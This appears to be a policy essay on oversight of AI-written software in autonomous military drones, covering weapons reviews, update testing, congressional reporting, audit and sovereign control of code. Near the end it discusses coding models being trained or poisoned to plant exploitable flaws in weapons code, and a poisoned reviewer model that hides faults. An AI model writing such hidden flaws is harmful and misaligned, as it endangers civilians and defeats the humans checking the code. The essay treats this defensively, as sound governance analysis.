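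An official could reasonably cite two passages of Directive 3000.09 when asking a contractor about its coding models, though the directive does not quite require the question. The first requires weapons to have technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. The second repeats a principle that staff should understand the development processes behind the department's AI capabilities, but it is weaker support because the boundary module is not itself an AI capability. The directive also lists supply chain infiltration among the causes of failure, which gives an official worried about a poisoned coding model another reason to ask.

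Weapons reviewers rely on test results, which are weaker evidence if one AI model wrote both the code and the tests. Authorship is therefore relevant to the review, despite the good argument that the law concerns what the weapon does to people, whoever wrote its code. It would be enough for the testers to state which components a model wrote and who checked them independently. The lawyer doesn't need the prompt history.

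### Whether orchestration software is a weapon

Testing, legal review and approval apply only to something that officials recognise as a weapon. CSIS argues that the usual view of what counts as a weapon is too narrow, because a drone may be only the last step in a process that software controls. The software combines sensor feeds, selects targets and determines when to strike. CSIS wants the department to treat this software as a weapon system in its own right, and to change the definition, regulations and military training accordingly.

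In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) agrees that disputes over the meaning of "autonomous weapons" have become a serious problem, but argues for updating the existing definitions.

Suppose an orchestration program finds 20 vehicles in the sensor feeds and assigns one to each of 20 drones. Each drone can fly only to its assigned target. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator, defined as a person, selected the target. No person selected these targets, so the drones and the program together are an autonomous weapon under the existing wording, even though each drone looks semi-autonomous on its own. This supports Tan's position.

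The timing of purchases supports CSIS's position. The department might first buy the program to coordinate unarmed scouts, a use the directive does not cover. If someone connects it years later to armed drones already approved as semi-autonomous weapons, each part will have its own paperwork, and no one may think to request a review of the combination. If the program had counted as a weapon system from the start, somebody would have had to review it.

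Neither position resolves the case in which an officer sees the 20 assignments on a screen and approves them all with one click ten seconds later. Formally, an operator has selected the targets, so calling the program a weapon system would make it a semi-autonomous one, which is exempt from senior review. To cover this case, the directive would have to define what selecting a target involves, such as how much time and information the operator needs.

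The question may soon matter in practice. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 targeting doctrine that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing the department's current AI and the doctrine is about future systems.

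CSIS's proposal could also cover too much. Ukraine's Delta began as a map, which helps soldiers find targets. If all software that contributes to a strike were a weapon, adding a weather layer to Delta might require a legal review. A narrower rule would count a program as part of a weapon system when its output determines which target a weapon will strike, wherever the program runs. The department could add this rule in one sentence, and it would achieve most of what CSIS wants from the review process without creating a new category of weapon. Tan's approach therefore seems better on this point.

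### When the software changes every week

Officials approve a particular version of a drone for a particular use. If the contractor then changes the software, Directive 3000.09 has separate rules for testing, senior review and legal review. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational testing, further changes must be appropriately verified and tested to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside its earlier approval. Legal review is required for a "modification", which the directive does not define.

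#### The case for speed

Slow approval can leave soldiers with software that the enemy's latest jamming has made useless. It can also keep a known fault in service. If engineers have corrected the stale clock, drones still fly with the old code until reviewers approve the fix.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth adopted this argument for counter-drone systems in a memorandum of 28 September 2026. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must treat approval delays as operational risks. According to the department's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should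 generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials must reuse relevant test results and approvals from other parts of the government, and issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. These terms come from the September version of the memo. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

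Sharing test results seems sensible, because repeating the same test on the same software proves little. The rule on rejections is more questionable, because an official who must justify every refusal in writing, and whose delays count as risks, has a reason to approve when in doubt.

The department also wants to rely on experience in the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter in which the leaders of Project Agincourt, the department's effort to adopt autonomous systems faster, promise that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems the department expands. Combat can show whether a drone is useful and expose problems that a test range would never produce, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. A drone could perform well on 500 missions and still have a fault that sends it across a town on one mission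 in 1,000. In combat, there may also be nobody able to record which vehicles were tractors.

#### The case for re-review

The number of changed lines is a bad guide to what needs review. Suppose a contractor raises the maximum age of a position reading from two seconds to five, so that fewer drones come home under jamming. The edit changes one character, but at 15 metres per second, a drone can now travel 75 metres on an old reading, while the distance rule still allows for 30. It could overshoot the boundary by 45 metres. By contrast, a coding model might rewrite the entire map display without affecting any decision, provided that no operator relies on the display to stop the drone.

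Gradual changes are easy to miss as well. Suppose the contractor retrains the vision model every week, and each version mistakes 2% more tractors for tanks than the last. No weekly comparison would detect so small a difference, but after a year the model would mistake nearly three times as many (1.02⁵² ≈ 2.8). Testers should therefore compare each version with the one the officials approved, the same comparison that Directive 3000.09 requires for senior review.

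Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. A model that mistakes exactly 1 per cent of tractors has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through the test with 299 pictures. If the contractor submits a model of that quality every week for a year, and the testers use new pictures each time, the chance that at least one will pass is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93.

Testers can counter this by using more pictures when they expect many submissions. They also need to replace the hidden pictures from time to time, because the contractor gradually learns what is in the set, even from pass or fail results alone.

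#### Which changes should reopen the reviews

A full legal review of every weekly version would not work. Even at ten days per review, the contractor would have replaced each version before the lawyers finished with it. The better approach is for the lawyers to approve a range of behaviour once. For the tank-hunting drone, the range would include the type of target, the terrain, the limits on area and time, the ways to stop the drone, and the highest tolerable error rate for civilian vehicles. A change then reopens the legal review if it takes the drone outside that range, or if it undermines the evidence that the drone stays within it. A ministry could sort changes as follows:

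| Change | Tests to repeat | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| New wording of a status message | Automatic tests of the whole program | No |
| Coding model rewrites the route planner to the same specification | All tests of the planner, and flights with the complete system | Only if behaviour leaves the approved range |
| Vision model retrained to recognise decoys | Hidden pictures, including civilian vehicles | Only if error rates exceed the approved limit |
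| Maximum age of a position raised to five seconds | All boundary tests and proofs | Yes, because a limit has changed |
| Trucks added as a target | Full testing of target recognition | Yes, and senior review |
| Same software moved from desert to farmland | Tests in the new terrain | Yes, and probably senior review |

The last row involves no change to the software, so a system that checks only for new code would miss it. Commanders need to know which terrain an approval covers, as well as which software version.

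As coding models improve, it matters more whether a planner was edited or regenerated. A person who edits a planner usually changes a few functions, but a coding model can replace the whole program in an afternoon. The earlier test flights then no longer cover the code in use, and the new version may contain different mistakes even if it passes the same tests. The programme should therefore record whether a model edited or regenerated the planner, and test regenerated code as new code.

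Someone has to decide which row a change belongs in. The contractor has an incentive to call it minor, and a coding model's summary of its edits is weak evidence. The build system can automate part of the decision by blocking a release if the hash of the boundary module has changed, until a government engineer signs for the repeated tests. For other components, the engineer can classify each change and a second person can check a random sample of the classifications.

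Urgent fixes are the hardest to classify. Suppose engineers discover the stale clock while 5,000 drones are at the front, and a coding model produces a correction within an hour. The fix touches a safety-critical module, so it should have every boundary test and a fresh proof, which a computer may be able to finish the same day. Test flights and a full review would take weeks. The lawyers also need to be told about the fault, because their original approval relied on a limit that did not work. A time-limited approval is reasonable here, since the alternative is code known to be faulty. The usual safeguard for such an approval is a return to the previous version, but that would restore the stale clock. Until the test flights are complete, commanders should keep these drones away from any town they could reach.

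## Oversight from outside the defence ministry

The tests, legal reviews and approvals described so far all take place inside the defence department. If an official grants a waiver too readily, or a commander flies drones with the stale clock near a town despite the engineers' warning, the people best placed to notice will be working for the same department, and many of them will want the programme to succeed.

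Democratic accountability here means that someone independent of the programme can obtain the evidence, judge it and impose a consequence. A retired engineer might be able to judge the boundary module but can't obtain its code. A member of a defence committee might obtain the whole evidence package but have no staff who can understand it. An auditor might understand it and notice that no test covers a receiver that has lost its signal, but have no power to ground the drones.

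### What each overseer can see and do

| Overseer | Can usually obtain | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control, such as programme managers and ministry lawyers | Almost everything the ministry holds | Change or stop the programme at once |
| Independent testers | Test data and the weapon itself | Report that it does not work, and sometimes delay full production |
| Legislature | What it demands from the ministry, partly in secret session | Change the law, withhold money, block appointments |
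| Audit office | The ministry's records, including many secret ones | Publish findings and recommend changes |
| Courts | Evidence that bears on a case somebody has brought | Award damages, or order officials to act or stop |
| The public | Whatever the ministry publishes or somebody leaks | Vote and protest |

Internal control is the fastest and best informed of these, but it does not meet the definition because its officials answer to the same minister as the programme. Most of the others lack either evidence or power, so they have to work together.

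The oversight of an augmented-reality headset for US soldiers is an example of how this can work. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, recount that the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion in 2021. A year later, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had set no basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using the headset. At a hearing in 2023, a congressman revealed that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment. By then Congress had refused the $400 million the Army wanted for more headsets, and provided $40 million to improve the design. Overseers of drones depend much more on tests and logs, because a drone has nobody aboard to notice a fault such as a stale clock, whereas soldiers wearing a headset notice a headache within hours.

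Courts play a small part. Toh and Ayoub note that they almost never examine the conduct of war, and that civilian victims of US operations rely on ad hoc compensation. An injured soldier might sue the contractor, but the Supreme Court limited such claims in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned of any dangers known to it but not to the government. This defence should fail for the stale clock, which breaks the specification, but would probably protect the contractor for the abort route across the town, which followed an approved specification. The duty to warn also gives contractors a reason not to read AI-written code, because a contractor that never reads it will know of fewer dangers to report.

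### What the Pentagon has to tell Congress

Congress has added three reporting duties through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy law it passes every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, set them out:

- Under the act for fiscal 2024, the department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and explain the change.
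- Under the act for 2025, it must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver.
- Under the act for 2026, it must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reasons and the expected duration. It must be unclassified, but may have a classified annex.

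Before these laws, outsiders had little way of knowing whether the directive's senior reviews ever happened. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. In 2023 an official declined to say whether that had changed.

The briefing duty matters now because the White House ordered an update to the directive in June 2026. If the department has revised the directive without publishing it, the committees should still have received a briefing, though voters may not know about the revision.

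A waiver notice is useful but comes late. Suppose the deputy secretary waives the senior reviews for the tank-hunting drone on 1 March and forces start using it on 5 March. The notice may reach Congress on 31 March, after 26 days of operations. It does not have to include test results, the expected number of tractors or the name of the coding model, so a committee that wants those has to ask for them. Basumallik and colleagues note that the department can also extend a waiver past its expected duration without sending a new notice, and they propose requiring one.

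The 2026 act also requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but only those with at least 500 users a year within the department. This excludes a coding model that only a contractor's engineers use.

Members can also ask questions in hearings, with mixed results. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* describes a May 2026 hearing in which Senator Joni Ernst asked whether the department had formally reviewed its rules to see if they were keeping pace with its autonomous warfare group. The department wanted to raise the group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the framework "absolutely needs updating". As quoted, he did not say whether anyone had reviewed it.

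A committee could instead ask the contractor for material such as the prompts behind the boundary module. But President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of such requests and work with it in handling them, according to Defense Daily's *Officials*. The executive branch would then know what Congress was investigating and could influence the answer.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

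Congress may soon require much more, though on 2 December 2026 it had not agreed on a text. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The Senate's version got through committee but stalled over total spending and the conflict with Iran (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). In early December, negotiations were in their final stage and party leaders were considering merging the bill with a government funding bill (Common Dreams, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*). If this Congress ends in January without passing the bill, the next one, in which Democrats will control both chambers, will have to start again.

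The Senate committee's version is stricter. As Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would write the directive's review process into law, so the department could no longer drop the process by revising its own document. Weapons would have to let operators intervene, and would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would also record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository. Near misses are especially useful for finding rare faults. If a drone with a stale clock strays over an empty field, nobody is harmed, but its log could reveal the fault before it harms people in a town, provided that the log survives and somebody is required to report it.

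The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It gives the department a year to update its policy, which must include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and stop each use of force. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* adds that the bill would create a programme for tracking AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise in development and testing. The programme could capture problems that a record of weapon failures might miss, such as the poisoning of a coding model used by the department.

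Putting detailed rules into law makes them harder to evade but harder to correct. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that such rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them. They also point out that the Senate text does not address the existing waiver, which leaves the waiver's future unclear.

None of this achieves much if missing a deadline has no consequences. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds that other provisions in the Senate version of the bill restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Congress could attach the same modest penalty to a late waiver notice, and it would take effect without a new vote.

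### The independent test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the realistic testing of major weapons. The president appoints the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The office approves test plans, has access to the department's test data, and reports to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat conditions. A major programme generally cannot go into full production before the office has reported. The director is independent of the weapons programmes but answers to the secretary of defense, who can shrink the office.

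In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46. He argued that some of its functions were redundant and estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. Toh and Ayoub report that he also ended all contractor support, although the office oversees 268 weapon systems. That is nearly six systems per staff member, up from about three before the cut. The 2027 budget request would reduce the office's funding by two thirds, according to Liang, while the Senate bill would also make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies.

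The armed services' own test agencies run most of the tests, so they can still fly the drone despite the cuts. But the cuts make it less likely that someone outside the service will read the test plan and ask why the receiver is always either working or switched off. Cheap drones may get even less attention, because the office concentrates on major programmes.

Section 917 of the Senate bill could change who does the testing. The National Law Review reports that it would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and operational test authority. A committee staffer described the command's testing powers more cautiously to Breaking Defense (2026), as "some test and evaluation authorities". The Senate Armed Services Committee's own summary describes the bill as permitting the command, whereas Liang describes it as mandating one, so the command's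 status is unclear from outside. The House bill has no equivalent provision.

The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to have running by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November setting out plans for talks with Congress by the end of the year on "service-like" powers. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if no law follows. The new command might therefore gain some control over testing without a vote in Congress.

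There is a good case for letting the command run tests. Its crews would know the latest jamming and could try a new version of the route planner within days. The services already run operational tests under the test office's oversight, so it would not be unusual for a command to do the same.

But superiors will probably judge this command by how fast it fields drones. The National Law Review expects a single task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment, so the testers who find a fault may work for the people who promised a delivery date. The command's test authority is acceptable if the independent office still approves the test plans, sees the raw data and sends Congress its own conclusion. Even if the office has those rights, its staff of 46 might be too small to use them.

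### What the EU leaves to national parliaments

The EU AI Act (2024) leaves this subject to member states. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company uses them. The preamble's reasons are that national security remains each state's responsibility and that international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason is weak for AI-written code, because a weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not require reviewers to ask who wrote the code.

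The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as the vision model on a tank-hunting drone. If the army lends the police a scout drone to look for a missing child, the act covers that use, and the police need a system that complies.

The boundary module is most likely ordinary software, which the act would not cover even on a civilian drone. The act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the module infers nothing in flight. The act's preamble also excludes programs based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". People can write the module's specification, although a literal reader might deny that they alone defined its rules, because a coding model turned those rules into code.

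The EU therefore sets no minimum for testing, human oversight or incident reports in military AI. National parliaments can set their own minimums or use their control of spending. Germany's defence ministry submits contracts worth more than €25 million to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, before signing them. Committee members can then demand generation records and test results while the ministry can still negotiate for them. The US Congress, by contrast, receives notice of a waiver after the decision has been made.

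The Bundestag's defence committee can also turn itself into a committee of inquiry, and must do so if a quarter of its members ask. In Congress the majority normally controls subpoenas, so a president whose party holds both chambers faces fewer unwelcome questions. The German committee used its power of inquiry in 2013, after the ministry had spent more than half a billion euros on the Euro Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, and then abandoned it because certifying it for civilian airspace would have cost too much. The inquiry let the opposition bring evidence into the open, including testimony from the minister, but the opposition could not impose a consequence because the governing majority cleared him over its dissent.

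The financial threshold also suits ships and aircraft better than software. A weekly update to the route planner may cost nothing extra and so never come before the budget committee, although it can change the drone's behaviour more than a new airframe would.

### Whether secrecy rules out audit

Defence officials can argue that an outside audit of weapons software is either dangerous or useless. To judge the tank-hunting drone, an auditor has to know how it fails, including which decoys fool its vision model and how much jamming makes it return home. An enemy could use these facts, and each additional person who knows them makes a leak more likely. But an auditor who doesn't know them can only confirm that the paperwork exists.

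The first reply is that outside inspectors can hold security clearances, as some staff do at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. If several hundred of the contractor's engineers already work with the files, five cleared inspectors add little risk. The inspectors might still not get what they need, because companies also withhold information from the ministry. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2022 review by the Pentagon's innovation unit, which found that contractors left out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the department depended on them "to self-monitor". An audit office cannot get information from the ministry that the ministry never received, so the contract has to give both of them access.

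A classified annex lets officials publish a decision while keeping the technical detail secret. For the drone's waiver, the open notice could explain why troops needed it urgently, and the annex could describe the decoys. Officials will be tempted to move embarrassing facts into the annex too. The 2026 act limits this by requiring the open part to include the reasons, the description and the duration.

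Toh and Ayoub also recommend unclassified summaries of the department's inventories of AI uses. A summary for the drone could give the number of software versions in service, the share tested by someone other than the developer, and the number of flights that left the approved area. These figures would hardly help anyone jam the drone. But they could mislead voters, since a count of zero flights outside the area might only mean that most of the drones destroyed their logs when they struck.

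Auditors can also check whether the ministry followed its own rules, without studying how the weapon works. If 10 of a contractor's 200 released versions lack the required human approval, an auditor who examines 51 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. The ministry can also give the audit office a hash of each evidence package on the day of approval. The office could then detect any later rewriting, though the hash reveals practically nothing about the contents. A process audit can only supplement technical inspection, because it would pass a module with complete records and a stale clock.

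Governments sometimes suppress audits. In 2018 Australia's attorney-general made the auditor-general remove passages from a published report on the Hawkei, an armoured vehicle built by Thales, citing national security and the company's commercial interests. The removal restricted what the public could read, which is a real loss, but it did not prevent the audit, because the auditor-general had already examined the contract.

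Public ignorance is the more serious problem. Toh and Ayoub quote the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who warns that putting opaque AI inside secretive national security agencies creates a "double black box". They add that Congress often lacks the expertise and the incentive to examine these systems. Inspectors with security clearance can supply some of the expertise, but voters who can't see the findings have to trust that somebody acted on them.

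### Whether the chain of command is enough

The White House's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, places responsibility for military AI with commanders and agency heads rather than outside regulators. Its defenders can point out that the chain of command is itself democratic, since voters elect the president, who appoints the secretary of defense with the Senate's consent, and the secretary can dismiss an officer immediately. They can add that voters do not choose the auditors, and that dividing responsibility among several bodies lets each blame the others when a drone hits a civilian vehicle.

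Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, accepts much of this in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he wrote with Nguyen. He writes that experts from both parties have long wanted clear human responsibility, and that Trump's memo keeps more of the Biden memorandum it replaced than it changes. But he says the approach works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he doubts that many people trust this White House to do so. Nguyen, writing separately, wants Congress to put the revised weapons rules and the means of checking them into law.

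Critics object that self-supervision is not an audit. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) complains that NSPM-11 discarded the Biden framework of minimum risk practices without a comparable replacement. This changed less for autonomous weapons than it seems to, because the Biden memorandum left them to separate rules. The problem of self-regulation also predates the current administration. Toh and Ayoub criticised the Biden memorandum for leaving agencies to regulate themselves, because it did not require them to report to Congress on compliance.

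The critics have the better argument about evidence, because bad news has to pass up the chain through people it may embarrass. Suppose an engineer reports the stale clock, and each of five levels above her passes on nine in ten such reports. The secretary will then hear of about 59 per cent of them (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and voters of far fewer. Elections are also poorly suited to punishing a decision about one drone, even when voters know about it.

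The defenders are right that somebody with authority over the forces has to bear the responsibility, and an auditor cannot do that. Outside scrutiny need not remove that responsibility. The test office's annual report already goes to Congress and the secretary at the same time, and a law could require the same for every report of a drone leaving its approved area.

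## Sovereign control over code, models and terms of use

Sovereign control is a state's ability to inspect, change, run and stop its own military software without another party's consent. Voters can hold a government responsible for a drone's software only if the government can control it. Without that control, a minister may order a correction to the stale clock and then learn that only the contractor has the source code, or that the contractor has lost access to the coding model that wrote it.

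People use "sovereignty" for at least three demands: that the state can inspect, change and rebuild the code, that only domestic or allied models write it, and that no supplier can limit or switch off what an elected government lawfully uses. Meeting one does not guarantee the others. If a ministry runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers, the developer cannot switch it off, but the ministry knows little about how the developer trained it. The ministry could instead rent a domestic model over the internet and ask the company about the training, but the company could cut off its access.

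### Whether the state must be able to rebuild the code

The argument for access to the code runs as follows:

1. Faults and new enemy tactics will force the state to change the software while it is in service.
2. The original contractor may be unable or unwilling to make a change in time.
3. Nobody else can make the change safely without the source code, the tools that build it and the legal right to use both.
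4. A state should not depend on one company's consent for changes that could save lives.
5. So the state should secure the code, the tools and the rights before it buys.

The first two premises are easy to accept, since jamming changes every few weeks and contractors sometimes go bankrupt or raise their prices. Critics can challenge the fourth, because states already depend on single companies for jet engines. However, a ministry can stockpile spare engines for a war but not fixes for software faults that nobody has found yet.

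Many systems install only updates that carry the maker's digital signature. If a drone accepts no other signature, a defence ministry's engineers can correct a fault such as a stale clock and rebuild the module, but they cannot install it. The ministry therefore needs its own signing key that the drone accepts, as well as the source code, compiler, settings and tests.

It also needs legal rights. Under US defence procurement rules, the government's rights in non-commercial software depend mainly on who paid for its development. If the government paid for everything, it can normally use the software as it likes. If both sides paid, it can give the code to a rival contractor for government work, but it generally cannot do so if the contractor paid for everything. Commercial software comes with the seller's usual licence. Even when the government has these rights, it is entitled to receive the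 source code only if the contract also requires its delivery.

Coding models could make this system easier to exploit. If the government pays for the boundary module, the contractor could later have a model write a replacement overnight for $50 of its own money, then claim that the new module was privately funded. A ministry can prevent this by stating in the contract what rights it has to each named module, whoever pays for later versions. US copyright law requires a human author, so the contractor may own no copyright in code that a model wrote alone. But this does not help a ministry that has only the compiled program, because the contractor can still keep the source code secret.

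Escrow is a compromise for contractors who refuse to hand over their code. A third party holds a copy and releases it if the contractor goes bankrupt, stops supporting the product or meets some other agreed condition. But if the contractor updates the module weekly and deposits a copy only every six months, the copy may be 26 versions behind. The two sides may also disagree about whether a release condition has been met, while drones keep flying with a known fault. Escrow is useful only if the contractor deposits every fielded version and somebody regularly builds the program from the deposit and checks that its hash matches the version on the drones.

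### What the Air Force's common interface provides

A ministry that cannot repair a program might be able to replace it. The US Air Force has tried to make this possible with its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for connecting mission autonomy software to aircraft. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025) reports that the service uses A-GRA to define the interfaces between the two so that it can buy them separately. ExecutiveGov reports that the Air Force has published its architecture standards openly.

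In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that A-GRA had worked on two different aircraft with mission software from two companies. An official claimed this proved that the Air Force was "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor" (*Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*).

The mid-air switch from Shield AI's software, Hivemind, to Anduril's, Lattice, followed later that month. Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026) adds that the two programs completed the same test tasks in turn. In April, control of a Northrop Grumman test aircraft passed among three companies' programs during a three-hour flight, the Lieber Institute reports.

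These flights are good evidence that different companies' software can control the same aircraft, but weaker evidence that the Air Force could drop a supplier. Engineers had prepared each program for the aircraft beforehand, and the accounts come largely from the companies and the service. A replacement also has to pass its own tests and reviews. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the Air Force was not considering Lattice, the program that took over in February, for the first group of these jets.

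A common interface specifies the messages that programs exchange, but it does not give access to the code behind them. For the boundary module, it would define the format of a position reading and of the commands "continue", "turn inward" and "return". A module with the stale clock would still send "continue" in the right format. The Lieber Institute points out that much commercial autonomy software relies on proprietary algorithms, which limit how thoroughly the government can examine it in a legal review. The institute also expects modular systems to produce useful logs and test records, but these show how a program behaved only in the situations that somebody tested.

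The interface weakens the premise that nobody can make a change without the source code. If a coding model can write a new boundary module for a published interface in a day, the ministry has less need of the old code. It would still need the specification, tests and proofs to check the new module, so it should own those even where it cannot own the code. Replacing the code this way works for a small module with a complete specification, but it would not work for mission software that encodes years of flight experience, because nobody could fully specify what the replacement has to do.

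### Who should own orchestration software

CSIS argues that the US military should own the software that coordinates drones of every make. It claims that such an important capability cannot be held by a private company, just as the nuclear arsenal could not. Government ownership would protect the software from a chief executive's decisions and from damage to a company's reputation. It would also help if an allied government refused a particular company's product. CSIS thinks the military should state the problem and let industry, rather than officials, write the software to solve it.

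The nuclear comparison is weaker than it sounds because private contractors help run the American weapons laboratories. It still supports the narrower point that a state can own something without building it.

*Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, emphasises open architecture more than ownership. If the government publishes the interfaces, small companies can build a good sensor or airframe without building a whole system, and civilian manufacturers can contribute during a war. RUSI accepts that a long contract with one supplier can leave the government dependent on it. Britain limits this risk in combat management systems by keeping the intellectual property and periodically making the contractor compete again for the work.

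RUSI objects to state ownership on practical grounds. A government that owns the software has to integrate other companies' products and keep developing the system, but often lacks the engineers to do so. Research budgets are also politically easier to cut than spending on personnel or maintenance. Companies have already invested in autonomy software, so a government that insists on owning it may pay to recreate something it could have licensed. RUSI adds that industry-owned software can spread among allies, as has happened with SitaWare, command software from the Danish company Systematic.

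The two think tanks disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both want private developers and software that works with many makes of drone. A ministry needs to be able to inspect, change, rebuild and install the code. A good licence can allow this without ownership, but the ministry needs engineers even if it owns the code. The case for ownership is strongest for small parts that every drone shares, such as the boundary module and the interface, because a few government engineers could maintain them. For a route planner that changes weekly, a licence with source access and regular competition is probably better.

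### Whether only domestic or allied models should write the code

A ministry with full access to its code might still worry about the model that wrote it. The argument for excluding some models has four premises:

1. A model's developer, or a government with power over the developer, can influence the code the model writes.
2. A hostile government might use that influence to plant flaws in another state's weapons.
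3. The ministry's checks would miss some of those flaws.
4. Domestic and allied developers are much less likely to plant them, and their models are good enough for the work.

If all four premises hold, the ministry should use only domestic or allied models. Experiments support the first premise by showing that developers can train a model to write exploitable code in chosen situations, but nobody has shown that a current commercial model does so.

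#### Existing rules and European models

Several governments already restrict Chinese models. The US defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove from its systems AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer, the Chinese investment fund High-Flyer. It also bars contractors from using that AI on Pentagon contracts, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in February 2025. That ban mainly addresses data leaks from office computers and phones, and it would not stop a foreign subcontractor from running a downloaded copy of the model and delivering the code it wrote.

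A model's country of origin can also be hard to establish. In March 2026 the American company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 much further, but a flaw from the original training might have survived. A provenance record that names only "Composer 2" would hide the connection, so it should name the base model too.

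European governments want an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French AI company, that gives the forces and several public research bodies access to its models on French-controlled infrastructure. Mistral had already partnered with Helsing, a German company that makes military AI and drones. Mistral also publishes the weights of some of its coding models, so a ministry could keep a copy. These agreements reduce dependence on foreign companies, but they don't show how well the models write flight software.

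#### Three objections

A domestic model's weights are just as opaque as a foreign model's, but a state has more power over a domestic developer. Its courts can order the developer to produce training records, and its prosecutors can charge an employee who tampers with them. An ally's courts may do the same if asked. These legal powers don't protect against training data poisoned through public web pages.

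Friendly suppliers can also plant flaws. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland that sold weakened encryption machines to more than 100 governments, including some NATO members.

A second objection is that a weaker domestic model may write worse code. The ministry can measure the difference by having both models write the same functions and counting the faults that remain after its usual checks. It cannot measure the reduction in risk from planted flaws in the same way, because sampling reveals little about them. An enemy could also trigger a planted flaw in every drone on the first morning of a war, whereas accidental faults cause accidents at times nobody chose. A ministry could therefore reasonably accept somewhat more accidental faults to lower the risk of a planted one. It could catch some of the additional faults by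 using the stronger foreign model only as a reviewer, on a closed network. A poisoned reviewer might fail to report a fault or raise false alarms, but it could not insert code.

The most serious objection is that verified code may not need a trusted author. This argument is good when applied to the boundary module, if the module's specification is complete, but much weaker when applied to the route planner, because its specification will leave out things the ministry cares about.

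#### Whether maintenance depends on the model

Defenders of the restriction can reply that verification covers only one version of the software, and someone has to write the next. If a model writes 50,000 lines of code that no employee of the contractor understands, the contractor will need the model again to correct a fault. Whoever controls the model can then refuse access, raise the price or alter the model.

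The dependence is real but limited, because the code is ordinary text that another model can read. Burke, for example, completed his drone control station while switching among three companies' models. A larger system may be harder to hand over. The ministry can find out in peacetime by running a yearly drill in which a team without access to the original model must make a specified change and pass all the tests.

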